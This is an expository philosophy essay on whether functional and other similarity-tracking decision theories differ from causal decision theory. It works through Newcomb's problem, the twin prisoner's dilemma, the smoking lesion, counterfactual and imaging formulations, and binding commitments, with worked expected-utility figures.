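# Whether decision theories that track similarity between agents are distinct from causal decision theory

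## The decision problems, the theories and what "collapse" means

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Philosophers have disagreed for half a century about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) weights each outcome by how likely the act is to bring it about, while evidential decision theory (EDT) weights it by how likely it is given the evidence the act provides. According to a newer family of theories, an agent should treat her choice as settling what her copies and accurate predictors do, even though her act has no effect on them. Some critics doubt that such a theory can be stated coherently. Others think it can, but that the result is CDT in unfamiliar notation.

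### Twins and predictors

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, begin with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms with no means of communication, and each must either cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's winnings depend on both choices, and the twin's winnings mirror hers:

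| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the twin does, the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting, and she cannot influence the twin, so it seems she should defect. But twins who reason alike will almost certainly choose alike, so the realistic outcomes are $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each. Seen this way, she should cooperate.

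The same conflict is better known from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a transparent box A holds $1,000 and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing").

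The table above becomes the table for Newcomb's problem, with the same payoffs, if "one-boxes" replaces "cooperates" in the agent's rows and "box B is full" replaces "twin cooperates" in the columns. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems are essentially the same. He held that Newcomb's problem needs only a potentially predictive process, which may run before, during or after the choice, and a million that the chooser receives if and only if the outcome of the process would warrant predicting that she leaves the thousand. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the chooser in a replica of her predicament and observing what it does. A psychological twin is such a replica. José Luis Bermúdez has challenged the claim that the problems are the same, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends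 Lewis against him, but the calculations for the two cases require only the shared payoffs and a strong correlation.

### Conditioning and intervening

EDT ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had done them. In symbols:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the value the agent sets on o, and P(o | a) is her probability for o conditional on the act a, that is, P(o and a) divided by P(a). Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965, as Armendt states it, has this shape. In Newcomb's problem the formula gives:

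- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an agent who follows EDT takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the first figure as $999,000 in their EDT calculation, but give the correct $990,000 in the same calculation for their own theory.) With these payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

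CDT replaces the conditional probability with a causal one:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" is an operator that Judea Pearl introduced for reasoning with causal graphs, and Yudkowsky and Soares adopt it because it is easy to formalise. Other causal decision theorists write the same idea with conditionals. For Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a person weighing a major decision asks, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. A small graph of Newcomb's problem shows what the operator does. The arrows run from cause to effect:

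- disposition → act → payout
- disposition → prediction → box B → payout

Here "disposition" means the facts about the agent's mind from which she will act and which the predictor has read. Suppose the agent starts out evenly divided about what she will do, so her probability for a full box is 0.5. If she conditions on one-boxing, she infers a one-boxing disposition from the act and a favourable prediction from the disposition, and her probability for a full box rises to 0.99. If she conditions on two-boxing, it drops to 0.01. If she intervenes instead, she sets the act directly, cuts the arrow into it from her disposition, and recomputes only what lies downstream of the act, which on this graph is the payout alone. Her probability for a full box then stays at 0.5 whichever act she sets.

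Nothing depends on the 0.5. Let p be whatever probability she gives to a full box. Then CDT's formula yields:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, the expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every value of p. An agent who knows that she follows CDT can work out that the predictor foresaw that she would take both boxes. Her p will therefore be close to 0, and she will take both and leave with $1,000. Even if she were 99% sure that the opaque box was full, she would still take both. The same calculation applies to the twin case if p is her probability that the twin cooperates, and the expected payoff of defecting is again $1,000 higher.

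Many people find this result absurd, since nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and nearly everyone who takes two leaves with a thousand. Schwarz gives the causal decision theorist's answer in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. People who fly business class are on average richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket does not make anyone rich. Similarly, one-boxers were lucky in their options. They could choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. Schwarz adds an argument that goes back to Nozick. A friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wished the agent well would advise her to take both boxes, whether the opaque box was full or empty. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would tell her, and it would be odd to do something else.

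These arguments are good if the contents of the box are related to the agent's choice in the same way that a traveller's bank balance is related to her ticket. People who want a theory that tracks similarity between agents reject that comparison. They think the prediction depends on how the agent decides in a way that a bank balance does not depend on a ticket, but it is difficult to say what kind of dependence this is.

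### The smoking lesion

EDT wins more money than CDT in Newcomb's problem, but causal decision theorists reply with cases in which EDT does badly. The best known is the smoking lesion, due to Brian Skyrms. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

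In the simplest variant, the people who smoke are exactly the people with the lesion. EDT then assigns the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 to refraining and $11,000 to smoking. An agent who follows EDT therefore refrains, giving up a harmless pleasure without changing her chance of cancer. Lewis said that such an agent "manages the news", a phrase Yudkowsky and Soares repeat. An agent who follows CDT holds the probability of cancer fixed across her two options, finds smoking $1,000 better at any value of that probability, and smokes.

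Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices the desire in herself already has all the evidence about the lesion that her smoking could provide, so for her P(cancer | smoke) equals P(cancer | refrain), and EDT permits smoking. Ellery Eells extended the argument to Newcomb's problem, where the agent's beliefs and desires are a common cause of her choice and of the prediction. He contended that once she knows them, her choice carries no further information about box B, so EDT recommends two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* collects the objections. Lewis and John Pollock pointed out that some agents do not know their own desires or do not act on them, and that a theory of rational choice ought to guide those agents too. Paul Horwich observed that an agent may know her desires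 but be unsure how they lead to her choice, so the choice is still informative. Eells answered with a dynamic version of the defence, which Howard Sobel thought did not make EDT agree with CDT in every case.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no wish to defend EDT, concede that the lesion is a poor case against it for another reason. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation between smoking and the lesion would disappear. The correlation survives only if the agent lives among people who decide by some other rule and doesn't know this. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers drop the example and use less contrived ones.

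It remains useful for saying what a third theory is supposed to achieve. An agent who faces Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion will do best, on average, if she takes one box and smokes. Neither established theory gives her that combination:

| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT (without a tickle) | one box | cooperate | refrain |
| CDT | both boxes | defect | smoke |
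| The desired third theory | one box | cooperate | smoke |

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper held that nobody can consistently make the choices in the bottom row. They argued that in both problems, a background process that the agent's act does not affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to accept a sure thousand. Someone who declines the thousand in one problem therefore has no basis for accepting it in the other.

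Yudkowsky answers by asking what an agent who follows CDT would pay for in advance. Before the predictor has examined her, she would gladly bind herself to take one box, since that causes the million to be there. She would never pay to bind herself against smoking, even before any cancer has begun to spread, because that has no effect on her health. CDT by its own standards therefore treats the two problems differently at the earlier time. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this difference to the predictor's use of a model of the agent's reasoning, whereas a lesion contains no such model. This is suggestive, but it doesn't establish the bottom row, because a causal decision theorist can accept the whole argument about binding oneself early and still take both boxes once the prediction has been made.

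In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky already sought a theory that recommends one-boxing, mutual cooperation and the causal answer in a lesion-type case that he calls Solomon's Problem. Functional decision theory (FDT), which he and Soares proposed in 2017, has the same aim. An agent's decision function is the mathematical function that maps her beliefs, goals and observations to her act. According to FDT, she should choose the output that would have the best results if it were the output wherever the function is computed or predicted.

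### Two ways to collapse

Even if FDT or a relative of it does deliver the bottom row, someone may still object that it "collapses" into CDT, which can mean two things. A theory collapses in form if its formula is CDT's formula with other inputs, such as a different graph, a different reading of "if" or a different set of options. A theory collapses in verdict if it recommends the same act as CDT in every decision problem. Neither kind of collapse implies the other, as plain EDT shows, though the two are easy to confuse.

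For two rules with one formula and different acts, take EDT and CDT themselves. As Schwarz presents them, both use the textbook definition of expected utility:

EU(A) = U(O₁) × Cr(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ) × Cr(Sₙ)

Cr(S) is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in a state of the world S, and each O is the outcome of the act A in the matching state. The definition comes with the condition that the states be independent of the acts. CDT requires causal independence and EDT requires probabilistic independence. In Newcomb's problem the states "box B is full" and "box B is empty" are causally independent of what the agent does, so CDT may use them, and two-boxing wins by $1,000 as before. EDT may not use them, because her credence in a full box shifts with the act. It may use the states "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", which have credences of 0.99 and 0.01 whichever act she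 considers:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

CDT has to reject these states because, once the prediction has been made, the agent's act determines whether the predictor is right or wrong. The same equation gives opposite advice under the two lists of admissible states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis noticed that the formula's results depend on how the states are divided, so he restricted the divisions that CDT may use.

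Yudkowsky and Soares make the point more generally with a single expected-utility formula that leaves open the probability of an outcome "if" the agent acts, which EDT, CDT and FDT each define differently. They draw on James Joyce, a defender of CDT, whose representation theorem covers both causal and evidential theories. Joyce thought the two differ over the standpoint from which to assess an act but not over how to value outcomes from that standpoint. If sharing this formula made two theories one, EDT would be CDT, which nobody believes. So the objection that a theory collapses into CDT in form has little force unless the critic also argues that a causal decision theorist could accept the new inputs as her own.

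The opposite case, two formulas that never differ in act, comes from within EDT. Schwarz describes a second method for computing evidential expected utility:

EU(A) = U(O₁) × Cr(S₁ | A) + … + U(Oₙ) × Cr(Sₙ | A)

Unlike the first method, this one does not require the states to be independent of the acts. It works with any list of states, as long as each state and act together settle everything the agent cares about. She can now go back to "full" and "empty", with a credence of 0.99 in a full box given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. The expected values are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. By Jeffrey's axiom for the value of a proposition, the second formula gives the same total for every suitable list of states. If the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, Cr(S | A) equals Cr(S), and the second formula reduces to the first. Wherever both methods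 apply, they therefore give the same total and select the same act.

Two theories collapse in verdict only if they agree on every decision problem, so one clear disagreement rules it out, provided that both theories start from the same beliefs about the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT, CDT and FDT all agree when every correlation between the agent's act and the rest of her model of the world is due to the act's effects. A great many everyday choices are presumably like that, and agreement on them is no evidence of collapse. Whether a theory collapses into CDT also depends on which version of CDT is meant. Narrow CDT holds fixed everything the physical act does not cause, while broad CDT counts whatever would be the case if the act were done, whether or not the link is causal.

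The first question is whether a theory that tracks similarity between agents can be stated coherently. An agent using such a theory must suppose that her decision function gave a different output. If the function is a mathematical object, that supposition could not be true, just as a sum could not have had a different result. The second question is whether the theory, if it can be stated coherently, really differs from CDT. It could differ only in its formulation, or it could recommend an act that no version of CDT recommends.

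## 1978 to 1999: Causal decision theory defined through counterfactuals

Whether a theory is distinct from CDT depends on what CDT says, and its founders formulated it in several ways. Armendt counted four versions, by Gibbard and Harper, Brian Skyrms, Lewis, and Howard Sobel, and found them very much alike in spirit but different in ways that matter to philosophers. Most of the founders, who did not have Pearl's do-operator, relied on counterfactuals, which are conditionals about what would be the case if something else were. Their formulas recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem only if one reads those conditionals in a particular way.

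### From outcomes to dependency hypotheses

Gibbard and Harper first published their paper in 1978, three years before the reprint of 1981. Their rule, which they share with Robert Stalnaker, is:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

The expression "A □→ O" means that if the agent did A, outcome O would follow. P is her subjective probability, and V(O) is the value she assigns to O. For each act, she considers how likely it is that the act would lead to each outcome. This is the probability of a conditional, P(A □→ O), which can differ from the conditional probability P(O | A) used in EDT.

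The rule works only if there is always a definite outcome that would follow from each act. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a bet on a coin toss that costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If you took the bet, you would lose either $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Both conditionals get probability zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero, and the rule ranks a terrible bet no worse than declining it.

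Lewis did not believe in definite outcomes of this kind, and Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, gave a more general rule:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete description of how the agent's present acts affect, or fail to affect, everything that matters to her. In Newcomb's problem, the two that matter are "box B is full whatever I do" and "box B is empty whatever I do". The agent does not know which is true and cannot influence it. She works out how well each act would do under each hypothesis, then averages the results for each act.

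Lewis then proposed that a dependency hypothesis is a list of counterfactuals, one for each act, about what the chances of various results would be if the agent did it. He therefore requires only that each act would give the results definite chances, while Gibbard and Harper require that it would have a definite outcome. The two rules agree when outcomes are definite, because the total probability of the hypotheses on which A would lead to O is then P(A □→ O).

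Lewis accepted definite chances "not without misgivings", as Gallow notes, and James Joyce rejected them as a general assumption. Joyce thought, for example, that if you had one more child than you will ever actually have, there is no definite objective chance that she would become a dentist. He and Sobel therefore used a still more general method called imaging, which I explain below with numbers. Skyrms thought counterfactuals were too ambiguous to build a theory on. He described his hypotheses as specifications of the factors outside the agent's influence, though he was content for others to translate them into counterfactuals.

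Gallow proves that all these formulas give the same values under certain conditions, chiefly that each act has a definite outcome and that each outcome settles everything the agent cares about. The choice among them therefore has little bearing on Newcomb's problem, though how one interprets "if" matters a great deal.

### Counting only effects

The counterfactual "if the agent did A, B would be true" can hold even when A does not cause B. Gibbard and Harper thought they could define effects in terms of counterfactuals. On their definition, B is a causal consequence of A when B would be true if the agent did A but would not be true if the agent did some alternative. Sobel instead put the causal requirement into the conditional itself. According to Schwarz's *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Sobel's "if A, then B" is true only when B is already true and would remain so if the agent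 did A, or when B is false and would come about as a causal consequence of A.

Schwarz adapts an example from Cian Dorr that shows why one might want this. Frank has devoted his life to defending a deterministic theory of the laws of nature, and the theory is true. He is fairly sure that he will not give $1,000 to charity today. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if Frank gave the money, the actual laws would not hold, because the actual past and those laws together lead to his keeping it. He would then have devoted his life to a mistake. Frank would hate that, so under Gibbard and Harper's formula he should not donate. Sobel's conditional avoids this problem because the theory's falsity would not be an effect of donating.

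Schwarz nevertheless thinks the restriction is untenable. Sobel's formula adds up the values of possible worlds, each weighted by the probability that the world would come about if the agent did A. With ordinary counterfactuals, these weights add up to 1. If Sobel's causal condition ever excludes a world that the ordinary counterfactual admits, the weights add up to less than 1, and the formula treats the missing probability as if it had value zero. In such a case, if an agent cares only about doing A and values every world in which she does it at 1, the formula gives doing A an expected utility below 1, when it should be exactly 1.

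It is odd to say that a whole world, including everything that happened before the agent was born, would be a causal consequence of her act. But if one refuses to say so, the result is even worse, because only worlds in which she actually performs the act receive any weight. Suppose she can take either $1.00 or $0.50 and is 90% sure that she will take the smaller sum. The formula gives 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.10 for the dollar and 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 for the fifty cents, so she should take the fifty cents. (Schwarz has 0.4 for the second figure, which does not affect the ranking.) If Sobel's condition instead never excludes a world, it has no effect, and his theory is the same as Gibbard and Harper's.

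Restricting the sum to particular outcomes instead of worlds does not help, because someone may care about speaking the truth for its own sake, and her utterance does not cause itself to be true. A causal decision theorist should therefore not count effects alone. The theorist does better to hold fixed whatever the act does not affect and value everything that would be the case if the act were performed, including the act itself.

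### Two readings of "if"

*Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2021) gives a simple case in which "if" is ambiguous. You are standing on a high roof with no safety net below. A friend says that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net and you would survive. Neither claim seems false. Your friend imagines you jumping with the situation otherwise unchanged, while you consider what must have been different beforehand for someone with no death wish to jump. You are "backtracking", which means inferring a different past from a supposed act.

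Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, accepted that counterfactuals are vague in this way and that context settles how to read them. One may say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both together. Lewis held, however, that people ordinarily resolve the vagueness so that the future depends on the present but the past does not, except perhaps in time travel. Under this standard resolution, backtracking arguments are mistaken.

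If the laws are deterministic, however, the same past always leads to the same present. Lewis's answer, which Bennett discusses in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, is that the most similar world in which the agent acts otherwise may contain a small "miracle", an event that breaks the laws of the actual world. For example, suppose an agent has taken both boxes and found the opaque one empty. In the most similar world where she takes only the opaque box, everything happens as it actually did, including the prediction, until a miracle occurs in her brain shortly before the choice. She then takes the opaque box and finds nothing in it.

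It is now possible to apply Gibbard and Harper's formula to Newcomb's problem twice. On the causal reading, the contents of the box stay fixed under the supposition of either act. If the agent thinks it equally likely that box B is full or empty, the formula gives:

- one box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

On the backtracking reading, she considers what the predictor would have foreseen if she acted in a given way. If she is 99% confident that the predictor would have been right whichever way she acted, she gives a full box a probability of 0.99 when she supposes one-boxing and 0.01 when she supposes two-boxing. These are the weights EDT uses, so the formula now gives EDT's figures of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

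Neither the formula nor the payoffs have changed. Lewis's formula behaves the same way if its hypotheses can describe backtracking dependence, which Lewis did not allow. The hypotheses are then "the predictor is right whatever I do" and "the predictor is wrong whatever I do", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. CDT had to reject these same states in the previous section because the act determines whether the predictor is right, but the act no longer determines this when "if" is read as backtracking.

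Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defended the backtracking reading for this problem. He could start from Lewis's concession that context settles how to resolve the vagueness of counterfactuals. The agent is almost certain that the predictor has foreseen whatever she is about to do. She is therefore almost certain that she is not in a world where she takes one box and finds it empty, and Horgan thought that she should decide by comparing worlds in which the predictor is right. A causal decision theorist will reply that this makes the predictor's record relevant in the way that evidence is, when the question was what taking a box would achieve. I doubt that Horgan's argument can move someone who is firmly on the other side, but it does show that they can't settle the matter by appealing to the word "if".

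Ordinary English does not settle it either. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who is obsessive about sleeping exactly eight hours. He can truly say that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. But the paper grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that their conditional does not backtrack. In his referee report *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz agrees with Horgan that a backtracking reading can become available when the predictor is highly reliable, but he finds the non-backtracking reading much more natural if the predictor has been wrong before.

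Without the stipulation, the formula can give bad advice. Schwarz's *An argument against some causal decision theories* describes someone who would like to go for a walk, but only if it is not raining, and it is raining heavily. Since she only walks in dry weather, there is a sense in which, if she went for a walk, it would not be raining. With that conditional, the formula recommends going out, even though she will get wet. The smoking lesion causes similar trouble. On a backtracking reading, the agent would have the lesion if she smoked, so the formula recommends that she refrain, as EDT does. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* presses a dilemma of this kind, arguing that those attracted to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop explaining CDT through counterfactuals.

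On the usual view, someone who grants the backtracking counterfactual, that the prediction would have been different if she had chosen differently, should take one box. John Martin Fischer claimed that she can grant this and still take both boxes, using the dominance argument that two boxes are $1,000 better whatever box B contains. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, defends the usual view and replies that Fischer's argument fails.

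### Collins on supposition

If the same formula can recommend one box, it is fair to ask what is causal about it. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, thought that "causal decision theory" was the wrong name. He writes expected value in a form that both sides can accept:

V(A) = Σ v(w) × P_A(w)

Here v(w) is the value of a possible world w, and P_A is the agent's probability function after she revises it to make A certain. The sum runs over the worlds in which A is true. Causal and evidential theorists disagree only about how to revise the probability function, with EDT using conditioning and CDT using imaging.

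Collins explains conditioning and imaging with a picture from Bas van Fraassen. Each point on a table is a possible world, and mud covers the table, thicker where worlds are more probable. Conditioning on A wipes away all the mud outside the region where A is true, and the remaining mud keeps its proportions. Imaging on A moves each bit of mud outside that region to the closest point inside it, and leaves the mud already inside where it is.

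In this example, an agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and she trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time. The first column of figures below shows her starting credences, and the other columns show how they change when she supposes that she takes one box.

| World | Starting credence | Conditioning | Imaging, contents of the box fixed | Imaging, predictor's success fixed |
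|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging on one-boxing moves the 0.495 probability of "two boxes, empty" to the closest world where the agent takes one box. That world is "one box, empty" if we hold the contents fixed, but "one box, full" if we hold the predictor's success fixed, because the predictor is right in both that world and the original. Whether imaging favours taking two boxes therefore depends on which worlds count as close.

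Collins says that conditioning suits "updating" and imaging suits "supposing", two terms he borrows from Skyrms. Updating is what one does on receiving new information, while supposing is considering what would be the case if a hypothesis were true. The definition of imaging does not mention causes. Collins suggests that the theory is called "causal" because many philosophers use the same conditionals to analyse causation.

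Collins also has a reason to care about imaging that is unrelated to causes. Lewis had proved that if an agent revises her beliefs by conditioning, her degree of desire for a proposition cannot in general equal her degree of belief that its truth would be good. Collins shows that the two can be equal if she instead uses a method like imaging, where revising a mixture of two belief states gives the same mixture of the two revised states. A philosopher who thinks that degrees of desire match degrees of belief about what is good could therefore want CDT's formula without having any view about Newcomb's problem, which Collins deliberately leaves aside.

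I think Collins is right about the formula, but causation comes back in when we specify which worlds are close. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) explicitly requires that if an agent is certain that a state is causally independent of her acts, imaging on an act must not change her probability for that state. For example, learning that you own a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, but acquiring one makes you poorer. Fusco's requirement rules out the last column of the table. Without it, the formula can still be used, but it no longer supports the argument for taking two boxes. There is also no agreement on what closeness is. Hajek (2025) would replace talk of the most similar worlds altogether with an account of counterfactuals based on conditional chances.

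### Leslie's double

*Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (Leslie 1991) describes a link between agents that Leslie takes to be neither causal nor merely evidential. He imagines reaching what looks like a gigantic mirror, but when he puts out his hand, he feels flesh. The universe is deterministic and symmetrical, and the flesh belongs to his double, who does everything that he does. If Leslie throws a stone and kills a bird, his double kills one too. Leslie does not throw the second stone, because his double's hand accelerates it. But he can ensure that his double throws a stone by throwing one himself, because if he were to throw, his double would too.

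Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". Unlike causation, it is reciprocal, since the double also quasi-causes what Leslie does. Leslie also insists that he is not just giving himself evidence about the double. He holds that someone who wants a bird dead in the other half of the universe need only kill one in their own half.

The same relation can run backwards in time. A predictor, whom Leslie names Professor Laplace, has a computer model of the agent that develops faster than she does. By taking both boxes she quasi-causes the model to have taken both at an earlier time, and the model's choice then causes the professor to leave box B empty. No effect precedes its cause, and yet Leslie concludes that she had better leave the thousand alone. He reaches the parallel conclusion in a prisoner's dilemma against a replica, even an unreliable one. With payoffs of a thousand and a million minutes of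 freedom, and a replica that fails to match the agent's choice 8% of the time, the expected values are:

- stay silent: 0.92 × 1,000,000 + 0.08 × 0 = 920,000 minutes
- confess: 0.92 × 1,000 + 0.08 × 1,001,000 = 81,000 minutes

On Lewis's standard resolution, it is false that if Leslie threw a stone, his double would too. The closest world in which Leslie throws contains a small miracle in his half of the universe and none in the other, so the double does not throw. Leslie says that the double could not fail to throw "granted that he really was my double", but Lewis would not grant this under the supposition that Leslie throws. As with Horgan, the disagreement is about what to hold fixed, and Leslie holds fixed the likeness between the two agents.

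Leslie's appeal to quasi-causation has an advantage over unrestricted backtracking, because quasi-causation holds only between replicas. An arterial lesion is not a replica of a smoker, and the weather is not a replica of someone who walks in it. An agent who counts only effects and quasi-effects therefore takes one box, cooperates with her twin, smokes, and stays in when it rains. These include all the choices that the previous section required of a third theory. Leslie runs into trouble because he also counts bad replicas. He sees no significant difference, for the purpose of choosing, between a good model with a faulty electricity supply and a crude model with the same rate of error. But if models may be very crude, a predictor might "model" the agent by looking at one feature of her brain or her arteries. Leslie would then need to say what distinguishes a crude replica from a mere symptom.

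### What Joyce's theorem proves

The obvious candidate for a formal argument that would decide what to hold fixed is a representation theorem, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on rational preference. Joyce proved one in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). His theorem concerns an agent who supposes that she performs an act, then judges which of two propositions is more likely and which she would prefer to be true. If her judgements satisfy Joyce's axioms, there are probabilities and utilities that represent them, and she ranks each act by its expected utility on the supposition that she performs it.

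Schwarz points out that the theorem requires the agent's probabilities to remain coherent when she supposes an act, and requires her to be certain of the act under that supposition. The theorem allows any method of supposing that meets these conditions. All three methods in the table above do, because each column adds up to 1 and gives no weight to taking two boxes. Fusco likewise counts both conditioning and imaging as supposing. A later section considers whether FDT can meet the conditions.

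So Joyce's theorem shows that a causal decision theorist can have foundations as good as her rival's, but not that a rational agent evaluates her acts from the causal standpoint. Joyce himself preferred the causal standpoint, and he read the relevant probabilities as the agent's views about what would be likely if she performed the act. But he left their interpretation open so that other causal theorists could use his framework too, including those who analyse causation through chances or statistical relevance.

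### Broad and narrow CDT

The name "causal decision theory" can thus refer to narrow CDT, which always recommends two boxes in Newcomb's problem, or to broad CDT, which also counts non-causal links. The founders' formulas on their own fit either description. The founders meant something closer to narrow CDT, since they wanted an agent to ignore what she cannot influence. But Lewis's counterfactuals do not match narrow CDT exactly, because under them the laws of nature in Frank's case depend on a donation to charity, which does not cause the laws.

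Broad CDT is really a family of theories, because one still has to say which non-causal links survive when the agent supposes a different act. Its members can disagree with one another as sharply as CDT and EDT do:

| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow CDT | both boxes | defect | smoke |
| Broad CDT that keeps every reliable correlation | one box | cooperate | refrain |
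| Broad CDT that keeps only effects and likeness between agents | one box | cooperate | smoke |

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga calls a theory "suppositional" if it takes the value of an option to be its expected value on the supposition that the agent selects it. EDT is suppositional in this sense, so if "CDT" were stretched further to cover every suppositional theory, it would be uninformative to learn that a new theory collapses into CDT.

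The distinction also matters to later disputes over terminology. Brian Hedden has defended a "counterfactual" decision theory as an alternative to CDT, while Gallow replies that CDT has always been counterfactual. Whether a theory that tracks similarity between agents is "just CDT" depends on which CDT is meant. If the options are still to take one box or two, the claim is false of narrow CDT, because the similarity-tracking theory recommends taking one box. The claim may well be true of broad CDT, but a defender of the theory can accept that without changing any of her choices.

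## 1983 to 2012: Choosing a disposition or a plan by its causal effects

So far the agent's options have been physical acts, such as taking one box or both. If she instead chooses something like a character trait or a plan, which she can have before the predictor examines her, a causal decision theorist can see a point in one-boxing while keeping the narrow reading of "if". Several writers built theories on this idea, and most then had to explain why an agent who adopted a good plan should carry it out later, when it no longer benefits her.

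### The price of a commitment

Suppose that on Monday an agent who follows narrow CDT learns that a predictor will examine her on Tuesday and that she will face the two boxes on Friday. The predictor is right 99% of the time. A surgeon offers her an implant that will make her take only the opaque box. She knows that without it she will take both. An operation on Monday can still affect what the predictor finds, so her expected payoffs under CDT are now the same as under EDT, $990,000 with the implant and $11,000 without it.

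She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the operation. On Wednesday, after the prediction has been made, the implant would cost her $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, so the surgeon would have to pay her to have it. She applies the same rule on both days, but the operation can affect what is in the box only if she has it on Monday.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, call this kind of irrevocable commitment "binding". According to Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, it is uncontroversial that an agent who can bind herself before the prediction should do so. He does not think this makes one-boxing a rational choice, because the bound agent later executes her plan like an automaton and ends up with one box without deciding to take it. Simon Burgess made a similar distinction in 2004 by dividing Newcomb's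 problem into two stages. In his view, the agent should commit herself to one box while the predictor is still gathering information, but should take both once the predictor has finished.

The same division limits what an agent can achieve by rewriting her own decision rule. Suppose she does this on Wednesday and expects to meet many predictors, some of whom examined her earlier in the week. Against a predictor who has yet to examine her, a one-boxing rule is worth $979,000 more than a two-boxing rule. Against one who already has, it costs her $1,000. CDT therefore tells her to adopt a rule of taking one box if the examination came after Wednesday and both boxes otherwise. Likewise, she will cooperate with copies of herself made after the rewriting, since it affects how they behave, and defect against a copy made on Monday. The older copy may be just as similar to her, and may even rewrite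 itself on the same day for the same reasons, but she has no influence over that. Her new rule thus tracks causal descent from the rewriting rather than similarity.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers an extreme version of this, in which the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born. Nothing she does in her life can affect it, so even an agent who can bind herself at will takes both boxes and probably leaves with $1,000. The case bears on an old taunt from critics of CDT, who ask why its followers are not rich if they are so rational.

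Frank Arntzenius had answered the taunt in 2008 with a case in which followers of EDT end up poorer. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Whichever she hears, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because that bet pays more if she wins and loses less if she loses. She can therefore expect to lose $7 over the ten games. An agent who follows CDT ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees, and can expect to gain $7.

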